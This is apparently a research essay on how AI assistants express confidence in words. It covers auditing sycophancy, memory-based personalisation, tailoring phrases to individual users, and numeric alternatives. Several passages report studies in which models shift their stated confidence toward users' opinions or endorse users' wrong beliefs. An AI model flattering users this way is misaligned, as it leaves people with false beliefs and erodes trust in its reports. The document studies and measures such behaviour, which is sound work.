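The score is the average β times 100. At 0, the reply doesn't depend on the user's opinion, and at 100, it shifts as much as the user's opinion does. To avoid counting reasonable changes in the model's answer, the researchers chose claims on which users were unlikely to have information the model lacked, and discarded messages that contained new evidence.

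In August 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 28, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 16, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7, and Claude Fable 5 scored 1, which could be chance. Suppose a model expresses 70% confidence in a claim to an undecided user. To a user who is 90% sure of the claim, it would express about 81% if its score were 28 and about 73% if its score were 7. All 18 models scored higher when users assigned a task that took the claim for granted, with Claude Fable 5 scoring 19 and GLM-5.2 scoring 70.

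The ranking is more reliable than the exact scores. Two models wrote the users' messages, and in conversation every assistant scored 8 to 22 points higher on one writer's messages than on the other's. A model that never changed its position would also score 0, even if it ignored good evidence. The test covers only the assistant's first reply, so it would not detect a model that gives in when the user insists.

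The score also can't separate a change in the assistant's credence from a change in its wording, because the judges see only the text and read every reply the same way, whoever it was for. If Ben habitually writes "definitely", he sounds sure of his claims. But an assistant might also conclude that he needs strong words to understand that it is 70% confident. Using those words with him could be legitimate tailoring, but the judges would count it as pandering.

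An auditor can check whether the wording depends on Ben's opinion or on something else about him by changing his opinion and nothing else. Ben asks whether the museum is open, once believing it is open and once believing it is closed. If he hears "very likely" the first time and "possibly" the second, the wording depends on his opinion. If he hears "fairly likely" both times, it depends on something else about him. But this test would miss an assistant that exaggerates its confidence to win over sceptics, since the assistant would do that whichever way they lean.

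*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) separates flattery from a reasonable response to evidence by comparing three versions of a question: one with no opinion, one where another person expects a certain outcome, and one where the user expects it. Any shift in the model's answer between the first two may be a response to evidence. Any further shift when the opinion is the user's is deference. The study found such further shifts in the probabilities that models stated when they predicted how conversations would end and judged morality and cultural norms.

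The user's expertise provides another clue, since an expert's opinion is better evidence than a beginner's. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed with wrong beliefs 63.7% of the time on average when the user simply stated an opinion. Whether users called themselves beginners or advanced changed a model's rate by no more than 4.4 points, so the models hardly seem to have weighed the opinions as evidence. A model may also agree with a wrong belief because it doesn't know the answer, so *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts agreement as sycophantic only on questions that the model gets right when the user offers no opinion.

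### Memory makes flattery more likely

Several studies have found that assistants become more agreeable when given the kind of personal information a user model contains. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, then turned each student's conversations into a memory profile. They gave five models personal dilemmas in which an online forum had judged that the person asking behaved badly. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done something wrong.

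Without any context, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave such replies 30% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 36%. With memory profiles, these rates were 45 and 33 percentage points higher. GPT 4.1 Mini's rate was 16 points higher, up from 73%, and GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. The full conversations had a much smaller effect than the profiles on the first three models, possibly because the profiles came with an instruction to personalise.

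*Recalling Too Well* (2026) also compares memories with the conversations they came from. On science questions, models gave sycophantic answers 2.4 times as often with memories as with the chat history, though the rate was only 3.9% in the standard setup. *PersistBench* (2026) reports that switching memory off substantially reduced sycophancy in five models, but about 30% of answers still failed. An auditor who compares an assistant with and without memory will therefore find only the sycophancy that memory causes.

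These memory studies measured whether models agreed with users, but not the probability the models assigned to each claim. A model that stops telling users they were wrong may have changed its estimate or only its wording. But Atwell and colleagues did find shifts in stated probabilities. Taken together, these results make it unsafe to assume that an assistant with a user model changes only its wording.

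### Logging the credence beside the phrase

A company can make tailored wording easier to check by recording how it chose each phrase. For the museum answer, Ana's record would contain the assistant's credence before and after it saw her profile (70% both times), the phrase it chose ("very likely") and the user model's prediction of how she would interpret that phrase (70%). Such a record is as sensitive as the user model it contains, so an auditor might have to work inside the company's systems.

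With this record, the auditor can take all the answers with a logged credence near 70%, whatever wording users saw, and check whether about 70% were right. Ana's and Ben's answers can be pooled, which solves the problem of small samples. The auditor can also compare the credences logged before and after the assistant saw the user's profile to see whether the profile changed them.

The auditor still has to ask some users what they thought the phrase meant, because the log contains only the company's guess. The score should average the size of the errors regardless of direction, so that opposite misreadings such as Ana's and Ben's don't cancel out.

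All of this depends on the logged credence, which may be wrong. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study, found that models' stated confidence exceeds their accuracy on average. The auditor would notice this, because fewer than 70% of the answers logged at 70% would be right.

A harder problem is that the logged credence can depend on how the company obtains it. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models' ratings of their confidence in an answer were better calibrated when the answer appeared in the user's message than when it appeared as their own. The credence may also have little to do with how the model reached its answer. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that confidence expressed in words may reflect a style the model has learned.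 If the company asks the model for a credence after it has written "very likely", the log may only repeat that phrase as a number. The company should therefore fix the method in advance and estimate the credence before the assistant chooses its words.

Pooling can also hide errors in the log if answers logged at 70% are right less often for Ana than for Ben. In *Calibrated?*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) found a related problem in medicine. They gave nine models 2,364 exam questions with and without an added sentence about the patient's sexual orientation or religion. They measured confidence by asking each question ten times and checking how consistent the answers were.

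Adding a sentence that said the patient identified as homosexual lowered GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy from 78.4% to 75.4%, but its confidence score stayed at about 91. The model would have passed a test of whether confidence varies with identity, even though its confidence had become less accurate. A sentence saying that the patient was heterosexual lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points. The sentences described patients, not users, and some may have had a slight bearing on the diagnosis. Even so, an auditor who checks that credences stay the same across users should also check that accuracy stays the same.

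### Matched prompts with different users

An outsider without access to logs can send the same question many times and change only the user's profile. OpenAI used this method in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*. The researchers replayed 1.1 million first messages from real ChatGPT conversations under different user names, which they stored in the chatbot's memory or the user's custom instructions. They compared names associated with two genders and four racial groups.

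The same prompt can get different answers even when the name stays the same, so a single pair of replies can't show that the name caused the difference. One request was for 5 project ideas for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT gave both kinds of answer, in proportions that varied with the user's name. When the researchers changed "5" to "some", the proportions no longer differed by name.

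A language model compared pairs of replies without being shown which name had received which. The researchers counted how often a pair fitted a harmful stereotype, then subtracted how often it fitted the reverse of that stereotype, to allow for chance. For gender, the resulting rate was below 0.1% of random chats for every model, and the researchers found no significant difference in the accuracy or clarity of replies.

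That is reassuring about names, but the study didn't examine confidence wording, and its judge may not be reliable enough to assess it. The judge's ratings correlated with people's at 0.86 for gender stereotypes, but at only 0.48 for which reply used simpler language. The difference between "likely" and "very likely" is similarly subtle. An audit of confidence wording could avoid the judge by counting phrases. If the assistant says "very likely" in 50% of replies to one profile and 60% of replies to another, the formula above shows that detecting the difference takes about 385 replies per profile. The auditor can generate these in an afternoon, because none of the answers needs a known outcome.

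The audit also needs a control profile with irrelevant text. Jain and colleagues found that long conversations raised sycophancy by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro even when they were unrelated to the user, so a difference between a profile and no profile may come from the added text alone.

A test that changes only the user's name misses other signs of who the user is, such as writing style and choice of subject. OpenAI's researchers also replayed only first messages, because a different first reply could have changed what the user wrote next. An assistant that adapts its wording over 20 messages could therefore pass the test. Matched prompts can't show whether tailored wording works, because an invented user doesn't interpret words like "likely". Finding that out requires asking real users how they understood the wording.

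## Is it honest and fair to give two users different words for the same credence?

An auditor can establish that Ana and Ben got different phrases for the same 70%, but not whether that was acceptable. That depends on whether the assistant owes them the same words or the same understanding. It can't provide both, because they interpret the same words so differently.

### Equal words or equal understanding

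If the assistant says "likely" to both Ana and Ben, it treats them identically, but they form different beliefs. Phrases tailored to each user give both a credence of 70%. A defender of tailoring can say it matters more that users understand the same thing than that they read the same words, because users want the information and the words are only a way to convey it.

Translation already gives Japanese and English speakers different words for the same credence, and few people would call that unfair. A word-for-word translation could well be less fair, since Rathi and colleagues found that people rely more on hedged answers in Japanese than in English.

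Honesty is also an argument for using different words with different users. Ulmer and colleagues draw on an account of conversation as a cooperative effort, in which speakers try to be truthful and clear so that listeners gain true information. An adviser who doesn't know how Ana reads "likely" can use it in good faith for a 70% chance, but one who has learned that she takes it to mean 60% and still uses it that way knowingly leaves her with a false belief. So the more an assistant learns about how its users read such words, the harder it is to defend using the same word for everyone as the honest choice.

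The comparison with translation has a weakness, though. Anyone can see that a Japanese sentence needs translating for an English speaker, but a reader can't tell from an English sentence that it was worded for Ana. "70" and "21" can describe the same afternoon's temperature without confusing anyone, as long as °F or °C appears beside the number, but "very likely" has no similar label to show which user it was chosen for.

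Two phrases can also convey the same probability but leave different impressions. Ulmer and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Løhre and Teigen in which statements like "It is 60% certain" seemed more trustworthy, while those like "I am 60% certain" seemed more agreeable and engaging. If an assistant told Ana "it's very likely" and Ben "I'm fairly sure," both might estimate 70% but differ in how well founded they thought the figure was. The assistant could avoid this by using the same form for both users and varying only the strength of the phrase.

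Individual tailoring also helps heavy users most. The assistant learns more about them, so they would understand it better than occasional users would. But newcomers are no worse off than they would be with shared wording, and taking the benefit away from Ana wouldn't help anyone else. This defence doesn't apply to group tailoring, which can make the wording worse for many users even when their group label is correct.

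### Two colleagues compare answers

Suppose Ana works with Carla, who reads the phrases as the average person does, so that "likely" means 70% to her and "very likely" means 80%. Each asks the assistant whether a contract lets their firm cancel an order without a fee. The assistant is 70% sure that it does, so it tells Ana "very likely" and Carla "likely". Each correctly takes her answer to mean 70%, but when they compare answers, they see that the assistant used different words.

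Two users who compare their answers might conclude that the assistant is careless, or that it changed its mind between the two conversations. They might also treat the answers as two separate opinions, as if they had asked two lawyers. This third mistake is the most dangerous because, if both answers lean the same way, the users would find the agreement reassuring even though both answers express the same assistant's credence.

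The assistant's use of words matters here because people combine verbal forecasts differently from numeric ones. In eight studies with 7,334 participants, Mislavsky and Gaertig (2022), in *Combining Probability Forecasts*, found that people typically average advisers' numeric forecasts but are more likely to "count" verbal ones, ending up closer to certainty than any single adviser. If two advisers both call an event "likely", for example, participants say it is "very likely".

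Teigen (2022), in *Combining verbal forecasts*, describes a case in which two advisers forecast whether a hypothetical stock will rise. When both put the chance at 60–69%, most people concluded that 60–69% was right. When both said "rather likely", many people thought a rise was "quite likely" or even "very likely". Similarly, people given two forecasts of 30–39% stayed at 30–39%, but those given two of "rather unlikely" moved towards "quite unlikely".

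Counting isn't always a mistake. If an event starts out at even odds and two advisers have separate evidence about it, their probabilities p₁ and p₂ combine to

p = p₁p₂ / (p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)).

If two such advisers are each 70% confident, their answers together justify 84% confidence. But Ana and Carla asked the same assistant about the same contract, so the second answer adds no evidence and the right figure is still 70%. The table shows what each would believe after comparing answers. Ana reads Carla's "likely" as 60%, and Carla reads Ana's "very likely" as 80%.

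| After comparing, each of them | Ana, tailored words | Carla, tailored words | Ana, shared "likely" | Carla, shared "likely" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps to her own answer | 70% | 70% | 60% | 70% |
| Averages the two answers | 65% | 75% | 60% | 70% |
| Treats them as separate evidence | 78% | 90% | 69% | 84% |

If cancelling is worth the risk only when the chance is at least 75%, neither of them should cancel. With tailored words, Carla would cancel even if she only averaged the answers, and both would cancel if they treated the answers as separate evidence. The bottom row is an illustration, and real people who treat the answers as separate evidence may change their estimates less than the formula does.

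A shared word helps but doesn't remove the problem. In the published examples, people counted forecasts that used identical phrases, so two colleagues who both hear "likely" might do the same, in which case the table puts Carla at 84%. Strueder and Windschitl note that people often pay little attention to whether advisers are independent, though most of that research used numerical forecasts. It's also unclear why people count words. According to Chicago Booth's *More People Will Buy Insurance If You Reframe the Odds*, Mislavsky and Gaertig tested several explanations and found no strong evidence for any one of them.

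Still, if the assistant gives Ana and Carla the same word, they may notice the repetition and realise that they have only one opinion between them, which different words would hide. The examples involve two separate advisers, so we can't tell from them how much difference a single source would make.

The best defense of tailoring is that either colleague can ask for the number, and the assistant will say 70% to both. That would clear up the confusion at once, but they would first have to suspect that something is wrong, and two encouraging answers give them little reason to.

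### When an answer reaches someone else

A forwarded answer can mislead its reader even if there is no second conversation to compare it with. When Ana forwards "very likely" to Ben, his estimate ends up 20 percentage points too high. Whether this harm outweighs the benefit to Ana of tailored wording depends on how often other people read her answers. The log-odds model gives a simple threshold for that frequency.

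With B again for the variance of personal shifts and E for the noise, the expected squared error is B + E for every reader of a shared wording and E for a user with perfect tailoring. A recipient's error also includes the difference between two people's personal shifts, which has a variance of 2B if the two are unrelated, so it is 2B + E. If a fraction f of all readings are by recipients, the average error with tailoring is

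(1 − f)E + f(2B + E) = E + 2fB.

This is smaller than B + E whenever f is below one half. If B and E are both 0.36, a tailored answer has an expected squared error of 0.36 for Ana and 1.08 for someone she forwards it to. With a shared wording, the expected squared error is 0.72 for each of them.

The threshold stays at one half even when the assistant has only a rough idea of Ana's lexicon, because it then makes a smaller correction, which helps her less but also harms recipients less. If people tend to forward answers to others who read words as they do, tailoring can still help overall with even more forwarding.

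Most answers about museum hours probably have one reader, so forwarding is a weak objection to tailoring their wording, but it is a strong one when Ana posts the answer to a group of ten people, because the wording was chosen for only one of its eleven readers. The assistant can often tell that other people will read the text, because the user asks for an email, a report or a social media post. It could use the shared wording there and keep Ana's own wording for answers to her. One drawback is that Ana may see "very likely" in the conversation become "likely" in the email and think the assistant has become less confident.

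Averaging over all readers also lets Ana's gain offset an equal loss to a recipient like Ben, who never chose the setting and may not know about it. Someone who gives more weight to harm to bystanders than to an equal benefit to users would set the limit well below one half.

Tailoring also makes it harder to agree on what the assistant said. If the cancelled order ends in a dispute, Ana will truthfully testify that the assistant said "very likely" and Carla that it said "likely". A third person will reasonably conclude that Ana got the stronger assurance. A logged credence would show that she didn't, but the company has the log, and Ana and Carla don't.

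### What disclosure and consent can repair

Another objection to a hidden rule is that users might reject it if they knew about it. Anthropic's constitution for Claude similarly defines deception as trying to create false beliefs that people haven't agreed to and wouldn't agree to if they understood what was happening.

By this definition, the tailored phrase does well on the main point, because Ana's belief about the assistant's credence is true. But she may also falsely believe that the assistant would say "very likely" to anyone who asked. That belief causes harm only when she relies on it, as she does when she compares answers with Carla.

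Whether Ana would agree to a rule depends on what it adjusts. She has little reason to object if the assistant says "very likely" at 70% because she told it that the phrase means that to her, but good reason to object if it chooses its words by guessing her nationality or raises its stated confidence because she distrusts it. Asking what she would accept therefore separates acceptable from unacceptable tailoring better than banning different words does.

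But a company that never asks its users can easily convince itself that they would consent. Asking takes little extra effort here, because the assistant already has to ask Ana for her readings and can explain on the same screen what it will do with them. A page of published definitions would be a poor substitute, because few users would open it.

A vague disclosure that the assistant adapts its wording can change how users read it. Ulmer and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Bonnefon and Villejoubert in which people took "possible" to mean a higher chance for deafness than for insomnia, even though the two conditions were equally common. Bonnefon and Villejoubert attribute this to people expecting others to soften bad news out of tact. If Ana learns only that the assistant "adapts its language to you", she may suspect it of softening too, and add a few percentage points to the risk in every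 warning. The assistant has to tell her that it matches phrases to the probabilities she gave, and that its own estimate stays the same.

Telling Ana about the tailoring doesn't cover Carla or Ben, who read her answers without having agreed to anything. So consent can make tailoring honest towards the user, but it doesn't solve the problem of forwarded answers.

### Scientists, advertisers and doctors

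Philosophers, regulators and courts have argued for decades about whether to consider the average listener or the particular one. In *Inductive Risk and the Contexts of Communication* (2015), the philosopher of science Stephen John considers how much evidence scientists should have before they assert something. A scientist advising one client could ask for more evidence when an error would harm that client more. John argues that this doesn't work for public statements, because their audiences differ in their values and in what they have at stake. He thinks scientists should instead keep to fixed, high standards, so that anyone can tell how much evidence is behind an assertion.

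His argument favours a shared wording for any answer that will circulate, but it fits private answers less well, because the assistant is then advising one person. It also concerns the evidence needed before making a claim, whereas Ana's assistant has the same evidence and credence for every user and varies only the phrase. When the phrase matches how Ana reads it, she knows exactly how much to rely on the assertion, but Ben, reading her copy, can no longer tell.

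The audience matters more under American consumer law. In its *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), the Federal Trade Commission asks whether a claim is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances. If a seller aims a claim at a particular group, the commission judges it from that group's point of view. A claim about a cure may mislead terminally ill people more easily than others, and a drug advertisement that would mislead patients may not mislead their doctors. By analogy, a sentence addressed to Ana should be judged by what it leads her to believe.

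However, the statement deals with sellers who stand to gain from a false belief. It limits what they may claim, but doesn't require them to find the best word for each customer. It also treats a claim as deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. Taken literally, nearly all confidence words would count as deceptive under that test, since sizeable minorities take even "likely" to mean a probability well below or well above the average interpretation.

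In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court made what a doctor must disclose depend partly on the individual patient. Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, which gave her a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her doctor didn't mention the risk, the baby's shoulders got stuck, and he suffered severe injuries. The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The court added that a doctor doesn't meet this duty by bombarding a patient with technical information she can't be expected to grasp.

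Of the three, this comes closest to an argument for equal understanding, and it supports learning from what Ana has told the assistant about herself. But the court was deciding which risks a doctor must disclose, not how to describe their size. A doctor also has a continuing duty to one patient and can see whether she looks puzzled, while an assistant may have only a few lines of text about its user. Patients also rarely forward a consultation to their colleagues, as users may do with an assistant's answer.

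### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

Neither company's published rules mention two users who compare confidence words, but both contain relevant principles. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives each instruction a level of authority. Context or a user's history can override instructions at the lowest level, "guideline", without anyone asking. In OpenAI's own products, such as ChatGPT, personalisation must never override a principle above that level.

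"Do not lie" and "Don't be sycophantic" are one level above guidelines. "Do not lie" requires the assistant to be forthright about its confidence and forbids misleading users, even with kind reassurances. "Express uncertainty" was a guideline in the February 2025 release, according to the list in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. If it still is, the assistant may adapt how it expresses uncertainty to Ana, provided it doesn't mislead her about how uncertain it is. It could tell her "very likely" but couldn't inflate the figure to win her trust.

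The principle on sycophancy comes closer to requiring consistency. On objective questions, OpenAI wants the factual aspects of a response to stay the same however the user phrases the question. But this rule only covers differences in phrasing, and Ana and Carla could get different words even if they phrased their questions identically. It is also unclear whether "very likely" is a factual aspect of the answer or only a way of expressing one.

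OpenAI's rules don't always require disclosure to the user. They forbid the assistant to pursue goals covertly in ways that materially affect its content, unless there is disclosure and consent "at the relevant authority level". That level can be the user, a developer or OpenAI itself. In one of OpenAI's examples, a company tells its chatbot to hide which model it runs on, and the chatbot properly obeys. OpenAI also encourages outside developers to follow its limit on personalisation but doesn't require them to.

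These details come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later revisions. The December 2025 revision added principles for teenage users, and the August 2026 revision added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Neither revision's summary mentions personalised confidence wording.

Anthropic asks Claude not to convey more or less confidence than it has, but doesn't specify whether "convey" refers to what the user takes away or to the ordinary meaning of the phrase. If it refers to what the user takes away, "likely" conveys too little confidence to Ana, and Claude should say "very likely" once it knows how she reads the words. If it refers to the ordinary meaning, "very likely" conveys too much, however Ana reads it. The first interpretation fits better with Anthropic's ban on creating false impressions through misleading implications or technically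 true statements, since that ban is about what the user ends up believing.

Other passages support using the same words for everyone. Anthropic says Claude is in "an unusually repeated game", because it talks to so many people that dishonesty which seems harmless in one conversation can damage trust in all the others. Telling Ana "very likely" isn't dishonest, but thousands of users may still trust Claude less if they find that their answers don't match. Anthropic also wants Claude to help maintain good collective reasoning, which is harder when people can't compare what they heard.

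Anthropic does accept that honest answers can differ between users. In one of its examples, a person with a serious diagnosis may not want to hear how likely a treatment is to succeed, and Claude may gently find out what they want to know. This changes how much the user learns but keeps the meaning of each phrase the same. But Claude mustn't lie about its own reasoning, so if Carla's answer makes Ana ask whether Claude chose "very likely" to suit her, Claude can't deny it.

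Both companies' rules therefore exclude wording that flatters a user or exaggerates the assistant's confidence. They let a developer choose between using the same word for a given credence with every user and adapting the word to each user.

### Can an assistant be both consistent and adaptive?

Ulmer and colleagues want a model to express its confidence consistently and also to adapt to the user. They argue for consistency because each person usually has a consistent way of expressing different levels of confidence, even though people differ from one another in the words they use. They favor adaptation because people act differently on the same hedge, as their tolerance for risk varies with their personality and circumstances. They also want the model to take account of what the user already knows.

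These reasons for adapting have little to do with how people read the words. Ana and a bolder friend may both correctly take an answer to mean 70%, and she stays at home while he goes. The assistant could respond to her caution honestly by adding the museum's phone number, so that she can check before she leaves, instead of using a stronger word. If she knows little about the subject, it could explain more. An assistant can do both while using the same confidence words for everyone, so most of the adaptation Ulmer and colleagues ask for is compatible with the strictest kind of consistency.

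The two goals conflict only when people read the words differently. The assistant then has to choose between using the same words for everyone and conveying the same meaning to everyone. Human habits offer limited guidance on this choice. The research that Ulmer and colleagues review suggests that people have their own stable vocabularies but hedge more with a manager, a teacher or a parent than with someone of lower status. They adapt their wording to be polite, which can leave the listener with a less accurate idea of how sure they are.

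## Can numbers or user-chosen settings avoid the choice?

The assistant doesn't have to tailor its phrasing to Ana if it also gives a number. If it tells her and Ben that the museum is "likely (about 70%)" to be open, it doesn't need to know how either of them reads "likely". The number also stays the same when one of them forwards the answer to the other. Other designs keep some benefits of tailoring without all of its drawbacks, but pairing a phrase with a number has the most evidence behind it.

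### A number beside the word

Much of that evidence comes from climate reports. For *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community 13 sentences based on an IPCC report and asked what probability the report's writers had in mind. One group saw only the sentences, and another could also open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. A third group saw the official probability range beside each phrase, and a fourth saw a narrower range.

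When the text didn't include ranges, 53% of participants' best estimates fell outside the official range for the phrase, compared with 41% when it did. The median estimate for "very unlikely", which officially means a chance below 10%, was 33% without the ranges and 17% with them.

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a 2014 study with almost 11,000 valid responses from 24 countries in 17 languages. One group read eight IPCC sentences with the table of definitions available, while the other saw the official range beside every phrase. According to *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, a FERN news report on the study, readers' interpretations matched the IPCC's definitions 27% of the time without the ranges and 40% with them. For "very likely", Budescu reports a rise from 19% to 37%. The ranges also made readers' interpretations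 of the phrases more similar across languages.

Even so, six in ten readings fell outside a range printed in the same sentence. Some participants may have answered with their own view of the climate. Others may have hesitated to go above 90%, where the official range for "very likely" begins. An assistant could avoid the second problem by giving one number instead of a range, but neither study tested a phrase like "likely (about 70%)".

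These results raise the question of whether the word is still useful alongside the number. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) compared words, numbers and both, using 1,202 people from the United States and Canada. Participants read an invented intelligence report about 1,000 displaced civilians, which called it "likely" or "unlikely" that half of them would survive (or die). NATO's standard defines "likely" as 60–90% and "unlikely" as 10–40%. The table covers the 902 participants who had first seen that standard with its numbers.

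| What the report gave | Best estimates inside NATO's range | Best estimates of exactly 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Word only | 40% | 23% |
| Word and range | 69% | 6% |
| Range only | 69% | 3% |

Adding the range helped a lot, but adding the word to the range made no difference. People who saw only words gave median answers close to 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely". This may be partly because the sentence said that "half" of the civilians would survive, and careless readers could have copied that figure. But words still did worse when the researchers left out everyone who had answered about 50%.

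Adding a word to a number can even make people's estimates less accurate. In a 2016 study by Knapp and colleagues, which Mandel and Irwin cite, people overestimated the risks of a cancer treatment far more when they read "common" with "up to 1 in 10" than when they read only the number. An assistant could therefore drop the word and tell everyone that there is "about a 70% chance" that the museum is open. Budescu and colleagues still recommend using both, because readers differ in which they prefer.

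Institutions may see little reason to change. One of the IPCC's drafting authors told Verma, Howgego and Padma, who covered the 2014 study for SciDev.Net, that policymakers from 195 countries had raised no serious objection to the existing descriptions. That is weak evidence that the policymakers understood the descriptions. Ana wouldn't object to "likely" either, because she doesn't know she reads it differently from other people.

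### What a percentage leaves unclear

A percentage can look more exact than the estimate behind it. If the assistant answers a question ten times and seven of the answers agree, that share would typically vary by about 14 points (√(0.7 × 0.3 / 10)) between repeats of the test, so a figure such as "73%" would be far too precise. Rounding to the nearest ten changes the figure by at most five points, and adding "about" shows that it is approximate.

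A range shows the imprecision more openly, but it can have two meanings. "Likely (60–90%)" might mean that the assistant uses "likely" for any chance from 60% to 90%, or that its estimate for this museum is between those figures. Mandel and Irwin warn that readers may confuse the two. Readers do notice how wide a range is. In the Illinois experiment, people who saw a ten-point range beside "likely" thought the writers meant a range 19 points wide, compared with 32 points for people who saw the much wider official range. An assistant that prints a range should therefore give the range of its estimate for that answer rather than the range the word can cover.

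Weak numeracy is a problem for words with official definitions as well as for numbers, even though it is often used to argue for words. Mandel and Irwin found that people who scored higher on a numeracy test agreed more closely with NATO's ranges, with correlations of about 0.2. They didn't report the correlations separately for words and numbers, so the result doesn't show which format serves less numerate readers better.

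Even a reader who is good with numbers may not know what the percentage measures. In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?*, eight Americans who used AI chatbots looked at mock-ups of confidence labels, including one showing 85%. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. The researchers point out that a user who reads "85% confident" as "already verified" will probably check less than one who reads it as "85% likely correct".

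Eight interviews can show that these interpretations exist but not how common they are, and several people switched between them during one interview. In the same study, 5,151 people each saw a single chatbot answer, and most of the answers included some sign of confidence or sources. Participants initially trusted answers with percentages least, but the differences between displays were small and disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right.

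Participants also responded surprisingly little to the level of confidence. On a five-point scale of accuracy, they rated answers marked high-confidence 3.77 and answers marked low-confidence 3.62. This gap did not differ significantly between percentages and the other displays. The percentages were 85% for high confidence and 30% for low. If people had read these as the chance that the answer was right, their ratings should have differed far more, unless they relied mostly on their own judgement of the answer.

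An assistant could make the meaning clearer by writing "there's about a 70% chance this is right" instead of "70% confident". It could also explain that about seven in ten answers labeled this way are right. Both are easy to test, but the study didn't include either.

A longer answer also contains several claims, and a single figure doesn't show the user which one is doubtful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people answered difficult medical questions with the help of a language model. A single uncertainty score for the whole response lowered people's confidence in their own answers without making them agree with the model more. When each step of the reasoning had its own score, people also did less checking outside the conversation. When the display marked uncertain words, they agreed with the model more often.

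None of the displays reliably improved accuracy, so more detail doesn't automatically lead to better decisions. The methods for estimating and showing uncertainty also differed between displays, so the level of detail may not explain all the differences in results. The answer to Ana's question about the museum contains only one claim, so a single number is enough.

### Teaching a shared lexicon

If the assistant puts a number beside a confidence word, Ana can see at once what the word means instead of working it out from dozens of checked answers. After a few months, the assistant could leave out the number and rely on her memory. That may not work, because the people Wintle and colleagues tested mostly kept to their own definitions even right after seeing the official ones.

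People learn even less from a table of definitions. In the Illinois experiment, only 13.5% of participants' ranges for the four main phrases fell entirely inside the official ranges when participants could open the table, compared with 6.1% without it. Mandel and Irwin gave some of their words-only group a version of NATO's table without numbers, and these people's best estimates were not significantly worse than those of people whose table had numbers. Looking at the full table again just before answering helped people who saw only words, but they still did worse than people who saw the numbers in the sentence.

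A lexicon based on how people already interpret confidence words, like the lexicons by Ho and colleagues, should be easier to learn than an official one, but Ana would still have to unlearn her own interpretation.

*Towards Effective Management of Verbal Probability Expressions Using a Co-Learning Approach* (Fleiner and Vennekens, 2024) proposes that a person and an AI learn together which numbers the person's probability words stand for. In its fictional example, a technician repairs a phone that keeps shutting down and tells an AI partner what he thinks is wrong. He starts with the probability words in NATO's standard, then adds his own, and the AI repeats each statement to confirm it. Later, the AI repeats his statements with its numerical estimate in place of his word, and he corrects the number if it is wrong. Eventually, both use only numbers.

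Their method mainly helps the AI understand the technician, whereas Ana needs to understand the assistant. A developer could reverse it by having the assistant say "likely", ask Ana what chance she took that to mean, and then give her the number. The assistant would need to keep a record of her answers, but it could delete the record once she was comfortable with numbers. Fleiner and Vennekens haven't tested their proposal with users and say it needs empirical research.

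The proposal depends on people's willingness to use numbers. Mandel and Irwin review earlier studies which found that people prefer to give probabilities in words but to receive them as numbers. This suits an assistant, which can accept "probably" from the technician and answer him with "about 70%".

### Letting the user decide

An assistant could instead let users choose words, numbers or both. The company would need to store only that choice, which reveals almost nothing about the user. But users don't want the same amount of detail for every question. In the survey for *When Should I Trust This?*, 79% of 1,000 American chatbot users said it was important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident about health, compared with 59% for everyday questions such as recipes and trips. A useful setting might therefore show numbers for questions about medicines but only words for questions about museums,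 unless the user asks for more.

Letting users choose a format doesn't help someone who chooses words and then misreads them. The assistant could offer her a short exercise in which she says how she interprets a few phrases, and let her see and delete the result. The assistant would then be tailoring its wording to her with her consent. The remaining problem is that people to whom she forwards an answer may interpret that wording differently.

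The exercise must also allow for users who can't easily turn words into numbers. In the words-only condition of Mandel and Irwin's experiment, 11% of participants gave a best estimate of about 50% and said the phrase could mean almost nothing else. The researchers suggest that these people may struggle to connect verbal probabilities with numbers at all, although their numeracy scores were no lower than other participants'.

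Suppose such a user answers 50% for both "likely" and "very likely". The assistant might conclude that she reads every phrase too low and start telling her "almost certain" when it is only 70% sure. It could catch this mistake by also asking about "unlikely", since she would answer 50% again. It should then keep to the shared wording and offer to discuss an example with her.

Some users might prefer to control how much uncertainty they see. A display by Villavicencio and colleagues let people set how uncertain a word had to be before it was highlighted. Everyone who saw the display had this control, so we can't tell from the study whether it helped. These people did agree with the model more often, which is a reason to test such settings before assuming that choice makes people more careful.

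People who don't know that they interpret confidence wording unusually may never open a setting to change it. Most users will therefore see the default wording, so the developer still has to choose a rule for everyone who doesn't choose one.

### Adjusting only for the language

An assistant could use one set of confidence phrases for each language and ignore everything else about the user. This would account for users' stronger reliance on hedged answers in Japanese. A Japanese speaker who writes in English would get the English phrases.

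The design doesn't help Ana and Ben, who both write in English. The developer also has to build and check a lexicon for every language. If Ana uses another tool to translate her answer for a colleague in Osaka, the carefully chosen English phrase may become a poor Japanese one, while a number would stay the same.

### The same statement with a different explanation

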